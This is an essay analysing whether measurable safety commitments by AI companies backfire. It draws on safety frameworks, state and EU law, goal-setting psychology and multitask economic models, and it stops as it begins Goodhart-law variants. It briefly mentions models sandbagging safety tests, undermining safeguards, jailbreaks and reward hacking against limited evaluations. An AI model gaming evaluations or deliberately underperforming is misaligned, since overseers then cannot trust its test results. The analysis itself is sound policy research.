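# When measurable safety targets in AI company commitments backfire

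## What is a measurable safety commitment, and what would it mean for one to backfire?

A measurable safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer that is specific enough for an outsider with the right information to tell whether the developer kept it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and others have made such promises since 2023. Most of the promises concern severe risks from the most capable models: help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control.

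Measurable safety commitments are appealing because people can hold a company to a promise only if they can tell when it has been broken. The worry is that a company working towards a number will do whatever improves the number, which may not make its models safer. Economists and management researchers were debating both points long before AI companies started making commitments.

### Five kinds of commitment

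Some commitments specify resources. In 2023, for example, OpenAI pledged to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then on controlling superhuman AI. Checking that would require internal records of who used which chips, and for what. Other commitments specify a test result. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed to keeping its models' rate of lying below one half on a particular honesty test, which anyone with access to the model and the questions could in principle rerun.

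Much of the debate is about if-then thresholds, where a company names a capability and the safeguards it must have in place once a model reaches it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI may then release the model only with strong safeguards against misuse, and must protect it with stronger security controls. A model counts as "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a threat as dangerous as the worst known pathogens. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

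OpenAI's threshold is hard for an outsider to check because what counts as "meaningful" help is a matter of opinion. OpenAI uses test scores as a proxy for the capability, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written for regulators, describes the final decision as a holistic judgment on all the evidence. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a drafting aid from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a more precise threshold for cyberattacks, which a model meets if it solves, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. An outside tester could check whether a model meets it, given access to the model and a fair set of challenges. METR does not recommend its sample text as good enough, but the example shows that some thresholds are easier to check than others.

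Deadlines look like the easiest commitments to check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), for example, once required the company to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months, according to the policy's update log (2026). In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval to six months. It said the extra days had produced better tests and that it wanted to avoid rushed ones.

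The last kind of commitment is a promise to disclose. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded it, and in February 2026 it published one for Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone can check that the report exists, but it is much harder to check that it is candid and complete, which is a general weakness of promises to disclose.

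Many safety promises fit none of these kinds. In 2024, sixteen companies agreed to "prioritize research on societal risks" and to help address the world's greatest challenges. Unless a company stopped doing research altogether, it would be hard to show that it had broken either promise. Other promises fall in between. They are precise, but outsiders can't check them because the companies keep the records private. The resource pledge above is close to this.

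### What a frontier safety framework contains

If-then thresholds are usually part of a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. A typical framework lists the risks the company watches, sets one or more capability levels for each, and describes how and when the company tests for them. It also assigns safeguards to these levels and specifies who makes decisions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

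A framework also has to settle which risks get thresholds, and measurability can be one of the criteria. OpenAI gives full treatment to a capability only if the risk is plausible, severe, new, and either immediate or beyond remedy, and if evaluations can closely track the potential for severe harm. Capabilities that fail any of these tests go on a second list, for research, and have no High or Critical level. In April 2025 that list included sandbagging, which is a model's deliberate underperformance on safety tests, and the undermining of safeguards by the model itself. Some items are on the list for reasons other than measurability. OpenAI included some because they pose no direct risk of their own, and a few still trigger extra duties once a model is High in another area.

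### From voluntary promises to legal duties

The first big round of promises was almost entirely vague, with no amounts and hardly any dates. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed at the White House to test models inside and outside the company before release, share information about risks, invest in cybersecurity, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and publish their models' capabilities and limits.

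The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) repeated most of that list and added firmer commitments. Each of the sixteen signatories, now including xAI, Mistral and China's Zhipu, was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and a closing note required that companies be able to assess whether a model had crossed them. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. But the companies chose their own thresholds and could change their approach as long as they explained the change publicly.

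Legislators then built on the result. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and signed its milder successor in September 2025, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. In the findings that open the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), lawmakers noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. Such a company must:

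- write and publish a framework, and comply with it;
- publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk (roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident) and of how far outside evaluators took part;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

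California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. The state therefore enforces thresholds that companies set themselves. The statute requires a company to describe how it defines and assesses these thresholds, but not to make them measurable. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that California law sets no substantive standard that a model must meet before release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this arrangement, in which companies design the safeguards and government checks their claims, as a way to gather evidence while the technology is moving too fast for fixed rules.

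The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is nearly a copy of California's law, with the same size limits and the same duty to publish a framework and comply with it. According to Davis Polk, a law firm, the main differences are that companies get 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, a state office can write further rules, and the New York act has no whistleblower protections. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. However, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*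 that a draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws.

The European Union requires measurable levels, with an exception. Its AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission was to start enforcing them a year later. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

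That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to define risk tiers for each severe risk they identify. The tiers must be "measurable" and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must describe capabilities the model does not yet have. A company may use other criteria where tiers do not suit a risk, but not for the four risks that every signatory must assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of people. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for what its tests might have missed.

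The company still decides what counts as acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that setting the tiers in advance offers protection because the provider cannot loosen them when a release is near. That seems a little too strong, since signatories can update their frameworks if they give reasons in a changelog, and the Code lets them confirm a framework as late as two weeks before a model goes on the market. Samwald and colleagues seem to have expected some lawyerly reading, because a recital directs signatories to interpret every measure in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing severe risk.

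The requirement can be hard to meet for a risk like manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which is also the public summary of the company's framework under the Code, sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing before release. The full framework, which goes to the EU's AI Office, may contain more.

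California's law may reward companies for writing vague thresholds, because a precise one gives the Attorney General something definite to enforce. The European Code leaves less room for vagueness.

### Three ways to backfire, and a test

People who say that a target backfired usually mean one of three things. In narrow compliance, a company meets the wording of a commitment without serving its purpose. For example, a company that promised a framework by February might meet the deadline with a four-page document that commits it to nothing. In neglect of unmeasured risks, a company works hard and in good faith on the risk its target covers, but takes people and computing power from risks the target leaves out. Gaming means improving the measured result, or moving the pass mark, without improving what the result is supposed to measure. Training a model on the questions of a safety test would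 be a crude example. Gaming is one reason for Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people are rewarded for doing well on it.

Real cases are rarely that clear. Anthropic doubled its three-month testing interval just after missing the deadline, which looks like changing the rule to excuse the breach. But if the company was right that the shorter interval led to rushed tests that could miss some of a model's capabilities, then the original deadline did the damage and the longer interval served the rule's purpose better. The public record fits both readings, and Anthropic, which missed the deadline, is also best placed to know how good the tests were.

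A broken promise is something else. If a company pledges computing power and never hands it over, safety may well suffer, but the precision of the pledge did not cause the harm. It only made the harm easier to notice. Nor does a target backfire by doing nothing, as happens when the threshold is so lax that every model passes, or when the company would have done the work anyway. (An empty target can still do harm if it persuades lawmakers or customers to relax, and then it does belong here.)

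A target backfires only if it leaves safety worse than it would have been with no target or with a vaguer promise. Suppose a company promises strong filters against bioweapons questions by a fixed date and moves half of its manipulation researchers over to build them. The company is neglecting manipulation research, but if the filters prevent more harm than the lost research would have, its models are still safer than they would have been with no promise. A looser promise to reduce serious misuse might have led the company to divide its staff more sensibly. If so, the precise target backfired in the milder sense, because it did better than no target but worse than the vaguer promise, and the remedy would be to reword it rather than drop it.

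This test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what the same company would have done if it had made the other promise. For AI developers, the evidence is mostly a sequence of events, in which a company set a target and then people or priorities moved, along with explanations from companies and former employees who have an interest in how those events are understood. The sequence alone is not enough to establish that the target caused the change. Psychologists have run experiments on goal-setting for decades, and these at least include a comparison group.

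## What does goal-setting research say about specific targets?

Most of those experiments grew out of a theory by Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, two psychologists who study motivation at work. They argue that people perform better when they aim at a specific, difficult goal, such as selling fifty magazine subscriptions, than when someone simply tells them to do their best. In their 1990 book on the theory, they reviewed nearly 400 studies on tasks such as anagrams, sit-ups, sewing and welding. According to Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma's *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004), the vast majority of these studies focused on the benefits of goals.

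In a typical experiment, researchers give one group a target that only about a tenth of people would reach, tell another group to do its best, and compare how much each gets done. They report the result as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Locke and Latham cite effect sizes from 0.42 to 0.80 across meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. At the lower figure, the average person with a specific target outperforms about two-thirds of those told to do their best, and at the higher figure, nearly four-fifths. Locke and Latham thought goal-setting might be the most effective tool a manager has.

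### Why goals work, and when they work less well

A goal directs people's attention to whatever serves it and away from whatever doesn't. People with a goal also try harder, persist longer, and look for methods that suit the task. Telling people to do their best has much weaker effects because they can decide for themselves when they have done it.

Locke and Latham attach several conditions to the benefits of specific goals. People have to accept the goal and be able to reach it, they need feedback on their progress, and they can't have a conflicting goal. Hollenbeck and Klein found in 1987 that goals did nothing for people who had not adopted them. A company that has promised both thorough testing and a spring release date would fail the condition about conflicting goals.

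The effect also shrinks as tasks get more complex. When Wood, Mento and Locke pooled 125 studies in 1987, the effect was 0.76 on the simplest tasks, such as reaction time and brainstorming, and 0.42 on the most complex, which included business simulations, scientific and engineering work, and academic research. Some studies of complex tasks found no gain at all. Schweitzer and his co-authors suggest that this is because a difficult goal may discourage people from experimenting. In a simulation of air traffic control, Kanfer and Ackerman (1989) found that a performance goal interfered with learning the job, a result that Locke and Latham themselves cite.

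Research on how to control advanced AI is surely at the complex end, while publishing a report by a given date is much closer to the simple end. The theory therefore supports a deadline for a report more strongly than a numerical target for a research problem that nobody knows how to solve. But 0.42 is still a benefit, and these averages give no evidence that a specific target makes people worse at the thing it names, even on hard tasks.

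Newer evidence is more mixed. *The performance and psychological effects of goal setting in sport* (Williamson, Swann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 27 articles. Process goals, which concern technique, had an effect of 1.36. Goals for a personal standard, such as a running time, had an effect of 0.44, and goals about the outcome, such as winning, had almost none (0.09). Specific and non-specific goals did not differ significantly, although goal-setting theory predicts that they should. An effect of 1.36 from such a small literature is probably an overestimate, but athletes seem to gain most from goals about things they can directly control.

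*SMART goals are no more effective for creative performance than do-your-best goals* (2024) found that specific, measurable, time-bound goals did not improve creative performance more than telling people to do their best or giving them an open-ended invitation to explore. Results for students are mixed. *Reflective Goal-setting Improves Academic Performance in Teacher and Business Education* reports a randomised trial of 1,134 first-year students in which those who did a goal-setting exercise earned more course credits, but an earlier large experiment had found no effect.

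There is also some evidence of publication bias in studies of goal priming, a minor branch of goal-setting research in which researchers try to activate a goal without people noticing, for example by displaying a photograph of an athlete winning a race. Shanks and Vadillo (2021), in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, pooled 13 field studies and found that they were small and that there were signs disappointing results had gone unpublished. This does little to weaken the main theory, because openly telling someone to reach a number is a different intervention.

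### What the critics say goals do

The best-known criticism of goal-setting is *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009). They accepted that specific, challenging goals raise performance, but argued that managers use them like an over-the-counter remedy when they are closer to a prescription drug, with side effects that need monitoring. They listed many side effects, and the evidence for them is uneven.

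There is good evidence that specific goals narrow people's attention. In an experiment by Staw and Boettger (1990), which Ordóñez and colleagues describe, students proofread a paragraph supposedly meant for their business college's brochure. It contained both grammatical mistakes and blatant errors of content. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds of error than students given an explicit goal to correct either the grammar or the content.

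Part of this result may be obedience. Someone told to fix the grammar can reasonably conclude that the content is somebody else's job, and Staw and Boettger wrote that goals "inform the individual about what behavior is valued and appropriate". If so, the result matters more for company targets, because employees will also read a published target as a statement of what the company values. If a company has a numerical target for blocking bioweapons questions and none for manipulation, its staff can infer that working on bioweapons questions is better for their careers.

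Adding a goal for whatever people are neglecting helps less than one would hope. Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski (2002) found that people with several goals tend to concentrate on one. Gilliland and Landis (1992) gave people in a stock-picking task goals for both quantity and quality, and when both goals were difficult, people sacrificed quality. Ordóñez and colleagues suspect that people generally favor goals that are easier to reach and measure. The number of safety tests a company runs is easier to measure than how thorough they are.

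Goals may also act as ceilings, so that people stop once they reach them. The main evidence for this in *Goals Gone Wild* is a study of New York cab drivers by Camerer and colleagues (1997), who concluded that drivers aim for a fixed daily income and therefore go home early on rainy days, when fares come quickly. But the economist Henry Farber later analyzed records of every New York cab trip from 2009 to 2013 and found that drivers tend to work more when they can earn more. People may still ease off after meeting a target, but the cab drivers are poor evidence for it.

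Larrick, Heath and Wu found that people with specific, challenging goals choose riskier strategies and gambles than people with easier or vaguer goals. In negotiations, people with ambitious goals more often end up with no deal. That makes sense if falling short feels like a loss, because a gamble is then the only way to avoid it. For a company near a safety deadline, the equivalent would be to skip a check and hope nothing was wrong.

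The remaining side effects are harder to connect with safety commitments. Ordóñez and colleagues cite research suggesting that people focused on a goal help their co-workers less and enjoy the work less for its own sake. Mussweiler and Strack (2000) found that a challenging goal improved people's scores on attention and intelligence tests but made them doubt their abilities. Höpfner and Keith (2021) studied this kind of harm directly in *Goal Missed, Self Hit*, which includes an experiment that gave 185 people made-up feedback about their results. Ordóñez and colleagues also warn that aggressive goals can corrupt a whole organisation's culture, but they call this a postulate, and it would be very hard to test.

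### Lying about a near miss

The most important experiment for safety commitments is by Schweitzer and colleagues, because it measures what people report as well as what they do. In each of seven one-minute rounds, 154 undergraduates made as many English words as they could from seven letters. About a third only had to do their best. The others had a goal of nine words per round, which about a tenth of people had reached in a pilot study, and some of them could also earn $2 for each round in which they met it.

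The students then checked their own work against a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made nine words. Those who could earn money paid themselves from an envelope of dollar bills. The researchers left the room, and everything went into sealed boxes, so cheating looked safe. But each student had received a unique set of letters in an extra final round, which let the researchers match each claim to the words the student had made without learning anyone's name.

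| Instructions | Students | Average valid words per round | Claimed a false success at least once | False claims when one word short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 5.5 | 10.5% | 4 of 27 (15%) |
| Goal of nine words | 44 | 5.8 | 22.7% | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Goal of nine words, with $2 per success | 53 | 6.2 | 30.2% | 16 of 33 (48%) |

Most students were honest, even when they could earn money by lying. Those who lied did so when they had nearly met the goal. Students with a goal who gave both true and false reports averaged 5.0 words in the rounds they reported honestly and 7.5 in the rounds they lied about. They also seemed to want a justification for taking the money, since only one student took a dollar for a round without first claiming to have met the goal. Carelessness can't explain the pattern, because careless students would have understated their results about as often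 as they overstated them, and students with goals did not.

Goals had no reliable effect on how many words people made in this experiment, so they increased dishonesty and perhaps did nothing else. Schweitzer and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the one-minute limit, since much of the usual benefit of goals comes from people working for longer. That explanation is reasonable, and it means the experiment can't show how the harms of goals compare with their benefits.

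The results are also a little weaker than they look, because the researchers used one-sided statistical tests, which make it easier to reach significance. Under stricter two-sided tests, the paid goal group still differs significantly from the do-your-best group, but the unpaid goal group does not. The paid and unpaid groups also did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment can't settle whether a goal alone is enough to make people lie or whether money is also needed.

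A more basic problem is that the students told to do their best had no reason to lie, because nobody had told them that nine words mattered. The experiment may therefore show only that a target gives people something to lie about. That would be a real drawback for specific safety commitments, since a company that has promised only to "prioritize" safety can hardly lie about having done so, and has no need to. But a specific target also makes it possible to catch a false claim.

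Heath, Larrick and Wu proposed in 1999 that a goal divides results into success and failure, and that a near miss therefore hurts. The idea has held up better than much of psychology. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Goals as Reference Points*, lists one attempt, by Au and Feldman in 2024, as successful. They found strong support for the prediction that people are more willing to make an effort when a goal is close. They did not test cheating, but their finding is consistent with it, because some of what people do to reach a nearby goal is dishonest.

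### The 2009 exchange

Locke and Latham replied in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* They accused the critics of treating anecdotes as evidence and of writing like "reporters with an axe to grind". They also pointed out that they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals. They accepted the result of the word-making experiment but questioned whether it was typical.

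Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009), in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, answered that it was not typical, and that this was their point. Most laboratory tasks leave people no room to cheat, take unhealthy risks or ignore something the researchers aren't measuring, so hundreds of such studies could never have revealed these problems. They compared goal-setting to Vioxx, an arthritis drug that passed its clinical trials and was later linked to heart attacks. The first signs of that harm were also anecdotes. Latham and Locke (2009) responded once more in *Science and Ethics*, subtitled "What Should Count as Evidence Against the Use of Goal Setting?"

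Locke and Latham were right that the anecdotes are weak evidence. In the early 1990s, Sears gave its car-repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and California regulators found that its repair shops were doing unnecessary work 90 percent of the time. *Goals Gone Wild* reports that the company's chairman acknowledged that goals had motivated staff to deceive customers, but in the words it quotes he admits only to "an environment where mistakes did occur". Sears also took its staff off commission afterwards, which suggests that the way it paid them was part of the problem. In their reply, the critics added the example of General Motors, whose executives wore pins with the number 29 while they pursued a 29 percent market share with interest-free loans. But a carmaker that is losing customers has plenty of other reasons to offer cheap loans. The critics conceded that such stories do not prove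 causation.

The critics had the better argument about what the laboratory studies could find. A study that measures only the number of anagrams people solve can't show what they neglected in order to solve them. Narrowed attention is hardly a challenge to Locke and Latham's theory, since it is one of their own explanations for why goals work. The dispute is about how much harm narrowed attention does, which depends on how much of what matters the goal leaves out.

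The evidence supports a more modest version of the claim about cheating. The critics wrote that "the point cannot be overstated: goal setting motivates unethical behavior", but they based this on one experiment with 154 students. Later experiments point the same way, but much of that work came from Ordóñez and her co-author David Welsh, and the critics had asked for independent researchers on many continents. Their boldest claim, that in many situations the damage outweighs the benefits, has no real support. Testing it would require measuring the benefits and the damage in the same workplace and on the same scale.

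Locke and Latham's remedies also deserve some doubt. They advised companies to set up control systems, have the chief executive set an ethical example, and fire cheats no matter how much revenue they bring in. The critics called such solutions simple and often untested. At an AI company, the people who would run the control system usually report to the executives who made the safety commitment.

### Stretch goals and learning goals

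A stretch goal is one that people will probably miss. In 2014 Welsh and Ordóñez tested the effect of setting such goals one after another. According to Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers*, they had 159 undergraduates do a series of paid tasks under high, low, rising, falling or do-your-best goals. More people cheated under high goals, and the effect grew with each further goal. Starting with high goals was harmful even when later goals were easier. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (2016) adds that the goals raised motivation and effort at first, before the pressure wore people down.

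Welsh and Ordóñez attribute the cheating to depletion, the idea that self-control runs out with use. Large replication projects have since found little or no evidence of that effect, so the explanation may well be wrong even if the cheating was real. A simpler explanation is that people who keep missing a target have more near misses to lie about.

More moderate goals look safer. *Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change*, a meta-analysis, found that the best goals are difficult but achievable, and that it helps to set them publicly and as a group. Anthropic describes its own safety goals in nearly the same terms, as "ambitious but achievable".

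For complex work, Locke and Latham recommend setting a learning goal, which is to find methods, instead of a performance goal, which is to reach a particular result. For a safety team worried about jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give help its safeguards should block), a performance goal would be to get the success rate of known jailbreaks below 1 percent. A learning goal would be to discover five new kinds of jailbreak and work out why each one succeeds. The learning goal is just as specific, and an outsider with access to the team's records could check it. The team also has no reason to hide its failures, because each one counts towards the goal.

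*Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side* (Welsh, Bush and colleagues, 2019) provides some evidence, from laboratory and field studies, that learning goals reduce unethical behaviour without reducing performance. Harder outcome goals did more harm. The paper's explanation is that outcome goals put people in a defensive frame of mind, in which they mainly want to avoid failing.

Research on students suggests something similar. *Goals, norms, attitudes and self-efficacy as predictors of academic dishonesty* cites meta-analyses from 2021 and 2023 that link a desire to master the material with less cheating. The findings on students who want to outperform others are mixed. But these are attitudes students hold, not goals a researcher assigned, so it is hard to tell what causes what.

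Learning goals also have problems. Managers may not know when a task is complex enough to need one, as Ordóñez and colleagues point out, or how much learning would count as challenging. People can also inflate their results, for example by reporting one new kind of jailbreak as five. And a learning goal gives no assurance about the model. A team could meet the goal and the company could still release the model without fixing any of the jailbreaks the team found, so a learning goal can't replace a threshold that triggers safeguards.

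### From students to companies

Almost all the participants in these experiments were individuals working towards targets set by someone else, often for an hour or less. AI companies mostly set their own. Schweitzer and colleagues tested only assigned goals, and warned that goals people set for themselves might affect honesty differently. The most likely difference is that someone who controls the target doesn't need to lie about the result. *Goals Gone Wild* describes a chief executive who mixes goals that are certain to be met with goals too hard to be worth attempting. The mix looks reasonable on average but doesn't change how hard anyone works. When a company writes its own safety thresholds, setting them too low may therefore be a bigger danger than false reporting.

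The closest thing to evidence on firms comes from finance. Companies that give investors frequent forecasts of their quarterly earnings publish a measurable target they chose themselves. Cheng, Subramanyam and Zhang (2005), whom Ordóñez and colleagues cite, found that these companies met or beat analysts' expectations more often than less frequent forecasters, but also invested less in research and development. That looks a lot like neglect of what the target leaves out. But the researchers could not assign companies to forecast at random, and firms with less promising research might simply prefer to talk about the next quarter. Other work on company earnings has found executives talking down expectations, which makes the target easier to beat, and adjusting the accounts to meet it.

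A company is also made up of groups whose goals can conflict. Its safety team may take a threshold very seriously while its product team works towards a launch date, and the outcome will depend on which team prevails. Researchers in what they call the Carnegie tradition study firms this way. In *Decision making and problem solving in organizations* (2024), part of that tradition, Henrich Greve treats organisational goals as something that triggers and directs decisions. On this view, a published threshold can be useful even if it motivates nobody, because the safety team can cite it when the teams disagree.

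The students who lied believed that nobody could find out, and Schweitzer and colleagues thought goals might not increase dishonesty much where results are visible and people are held accountable for them. AI companies fall between these two cases. Many employees may know how a test went, and one of them could disclose it, but outsiders usually see only what the company publishes. If the laboratory results carry over, the commitments most at risk are those where the company runs, scores and reports the test itself, and the score has narrowly missed the target.

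Replacing "do your best" with a specific target might achieve more at a company than the experiments with students suggest. A student told to do her best at anagrams has nothing better to do with the next minute, so she probably tries. A company that promises to do its best on safety has products to ship, and each extra week of testing costs it money, so the promise is likely to be a much weaker instruction for the company than it was for the students. A specific target might also pull more of the company's effort away from everything else, a problem that economists have modelled by assuming that effort is costly.

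## Why might a company neglect what a target does not measure?

Most employees earn a fixed wage, even in jobs where the employer could measure results and pay for them. Standard economic theory implied that pay should depend on results much more often. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) pointed out that most jobs consist of several tasks, and that rewarding one draws employees' attention away from the others.

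One of their examples was the argument over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the test and give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Another was home renovation. Builders often finish late, and homeowners hate it, yet contracts for home renovation rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. Contracts for commercial buildings often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that commercial work is standardised enough for the buyer to check its quality, while a homeowner who paid for speed would get it at the expense of care and good advice. (They concede that homeowners also keep changing the plans, which would make a deadline hard to enforce.)

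A government or a public that holds an AI company to a numerical target is in much the same position as the homeowner.

### A model with two tasks

A simple version of the model shows when a target does this kind of damage. Suppose a company puts effort *m* into a safety task that its target measures, such as blocking bioweapons questions, and effort *u* into one that nobody measures, such as research on manipulation. It gains *a* from each unit of effort on either task, because it cares about safety to some extent or fears accidents. It gains a further *b* from each unit of *m*, because it wants to meet the target. The effort costs it

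(m² + u²)/2 + δmu

The squares mean that each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The number δ, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how work on one task changes the cost of the other. It is positive when work on one raises the cost of the other, as when both need the same few researchers, and negative when work on one lowers that cost, as when both use the same monitoring software.

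The company does best when one more unit of effort on each task costs exactly what it brings in:

m + δu = a + b

u + δm = a

Solving the two equations for *u* gives

u = (a − δ(a + b)) / (1 − δ²)

When *b* rises by one unit, *u* changes by −δ/(1 − δ²). A larger reward therefore reduces unmeasured work when δ is positive and increases it when δ is negative. If *a* = 1 and δ = ½, the company puts 0.67 into each task without a target. A reward of *b* = ½ doubles the measured work to 1.33 and halves the unmeasured work to 0.33, and a reward of 1 reduces the unmeasured work to zero. If δ is −½ instead, a reward of 1 raises the unmeasured work from 2 to 2.67.

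Holmstrom and Milgrom also calculated that, if the measurement is exact, the best reward for the measured task is its value minus δ times the value of the unmeasured task. When δ is ½, the best reward is half the value of the measured task if the two tasks are equally valuable, and zero if the unmeasured task is worth twice as much. A noisy measurement lowers the best reward further if the worker dislikes risk.

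The argument for a fixed wage comes from the extreme case where δ is 1 and the worker cares only about the total amount of effort. Any reward for the measured task, however small, then leads the worker to stop doing the unmeasured work. If the job is worthless without that work, as when a builder is fast but careless, the employer should offer no reward for results. This conclusion depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people will do a fair amount of work without such a reward, so it fails for a company that would do nothing about safety unless somebody made it.

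Nobody has measured δ for an AI company. It is probably positive over a few months, when the number of specialists and chips is roughly fixed, and lower over a few years, when the company can hire and train people and reuse its tools. Whether security work at Anthropic lost out to required safeguards depends partly on δ.

### Adding effort or moving it

In this model, a target also raises the company's total effort, which equals (2a + b)/(1 + δ). The company shifts some of its effort toward what the target measures, and either the increase or the shift could have the larger effect on safety.

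Suppose safety equals √m + √u, where m and u are the effort a company puts into the measured and unmeasured tasks. Both tasks then matter equally, and each has diminishing returns. A company with 100 units of effort does best to split them evenly, which gives a safety level of 14.1. If it promises to put 80 units into the measured task, only 20 remain for the unmeasured one, and safety falls to 13.4.

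| Situation | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target, budget of 100 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| Target of 80, budget stays at 100 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| Target of 80, budget rises to 107 | 80 | 27 | 14.1 |
| Target of 80, budget rises to 120 | 80 | 40 | 15.3 |

If the budget doesn't change, the target makes the company's models less safe. If the budget rises to 120, the models are safer than before, even though the unmeasured risk gets less attention. The break-even budget is about 107, so only 7 of the 30 extra units for the measured task have to be new. At that budget, the company has cut its unmeasured work almost in half, but its models are as safe as they were. Evidence that a company has neglected an unmeasured risk is therefore not enough to show that its target backfired.

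The example also favors the company because it starts from the best possible split. If the company had instead put 10 units into the measured task and 90 into the other, its safety level would have been 12.6, and the target would raise this to 13.4 without any new money. However, a vague promise that brought in the same 20 extra units and let the company divide them evenly would do slightly better than the target, at 15.5, though a vague promise would probably bring in fewer units.

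Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems that developers train against an evaluation covering only some qualities of their work. A quality that the evaluation leaves out counts for only (1 − λ) of its true value, where λ measures how far the system follows the evaluation instead of the purpose behind it. Wang and Huang prove that such qualities get less effort than they should, and they describe this as inevitable. But they assume a trade-off between qualities by fixing the total effort, so any effort the evaluation adds to one quality must come from another. They also compare the result with an ideal division of effort, not with what would have happened without the evaluation. A useful result of their model is that a system can neglect even a measured quality if the evaluation gives it too little weight.

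A safety target could increase an AI company's total safety effort or draw effort away from work the target doesn't measure. AI companies have found it easier to get money than people who understand the risks, and a launch date fixes the number of weeks available for testing. A target that a company can meet by buying something is therefore more likely to increase the total than one that takes up the time of its few specialists.

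Targets also tend to leave out the same kinds of safety work, because a numerical target needs a metric and most existing metrics cover the same kind of risk. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test for risks that researchers had already defined, for example with a fixed list of jailbreaks. Only 2 looked for dangers that nobody had foreseen, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. A company that chose its targets from these benchmarks would have many ways to measure whether its model refuses known jailbreaks, but almost none to measure whether it does something new and dangerous.

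### Goodhart's law

In the cases so far, a better result on the measured task has made models safer. Goodhart's law covers cases where it doesn't. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about statistical relationships that governments used to manage the money supply. He observed that any such relationship "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

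Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens.

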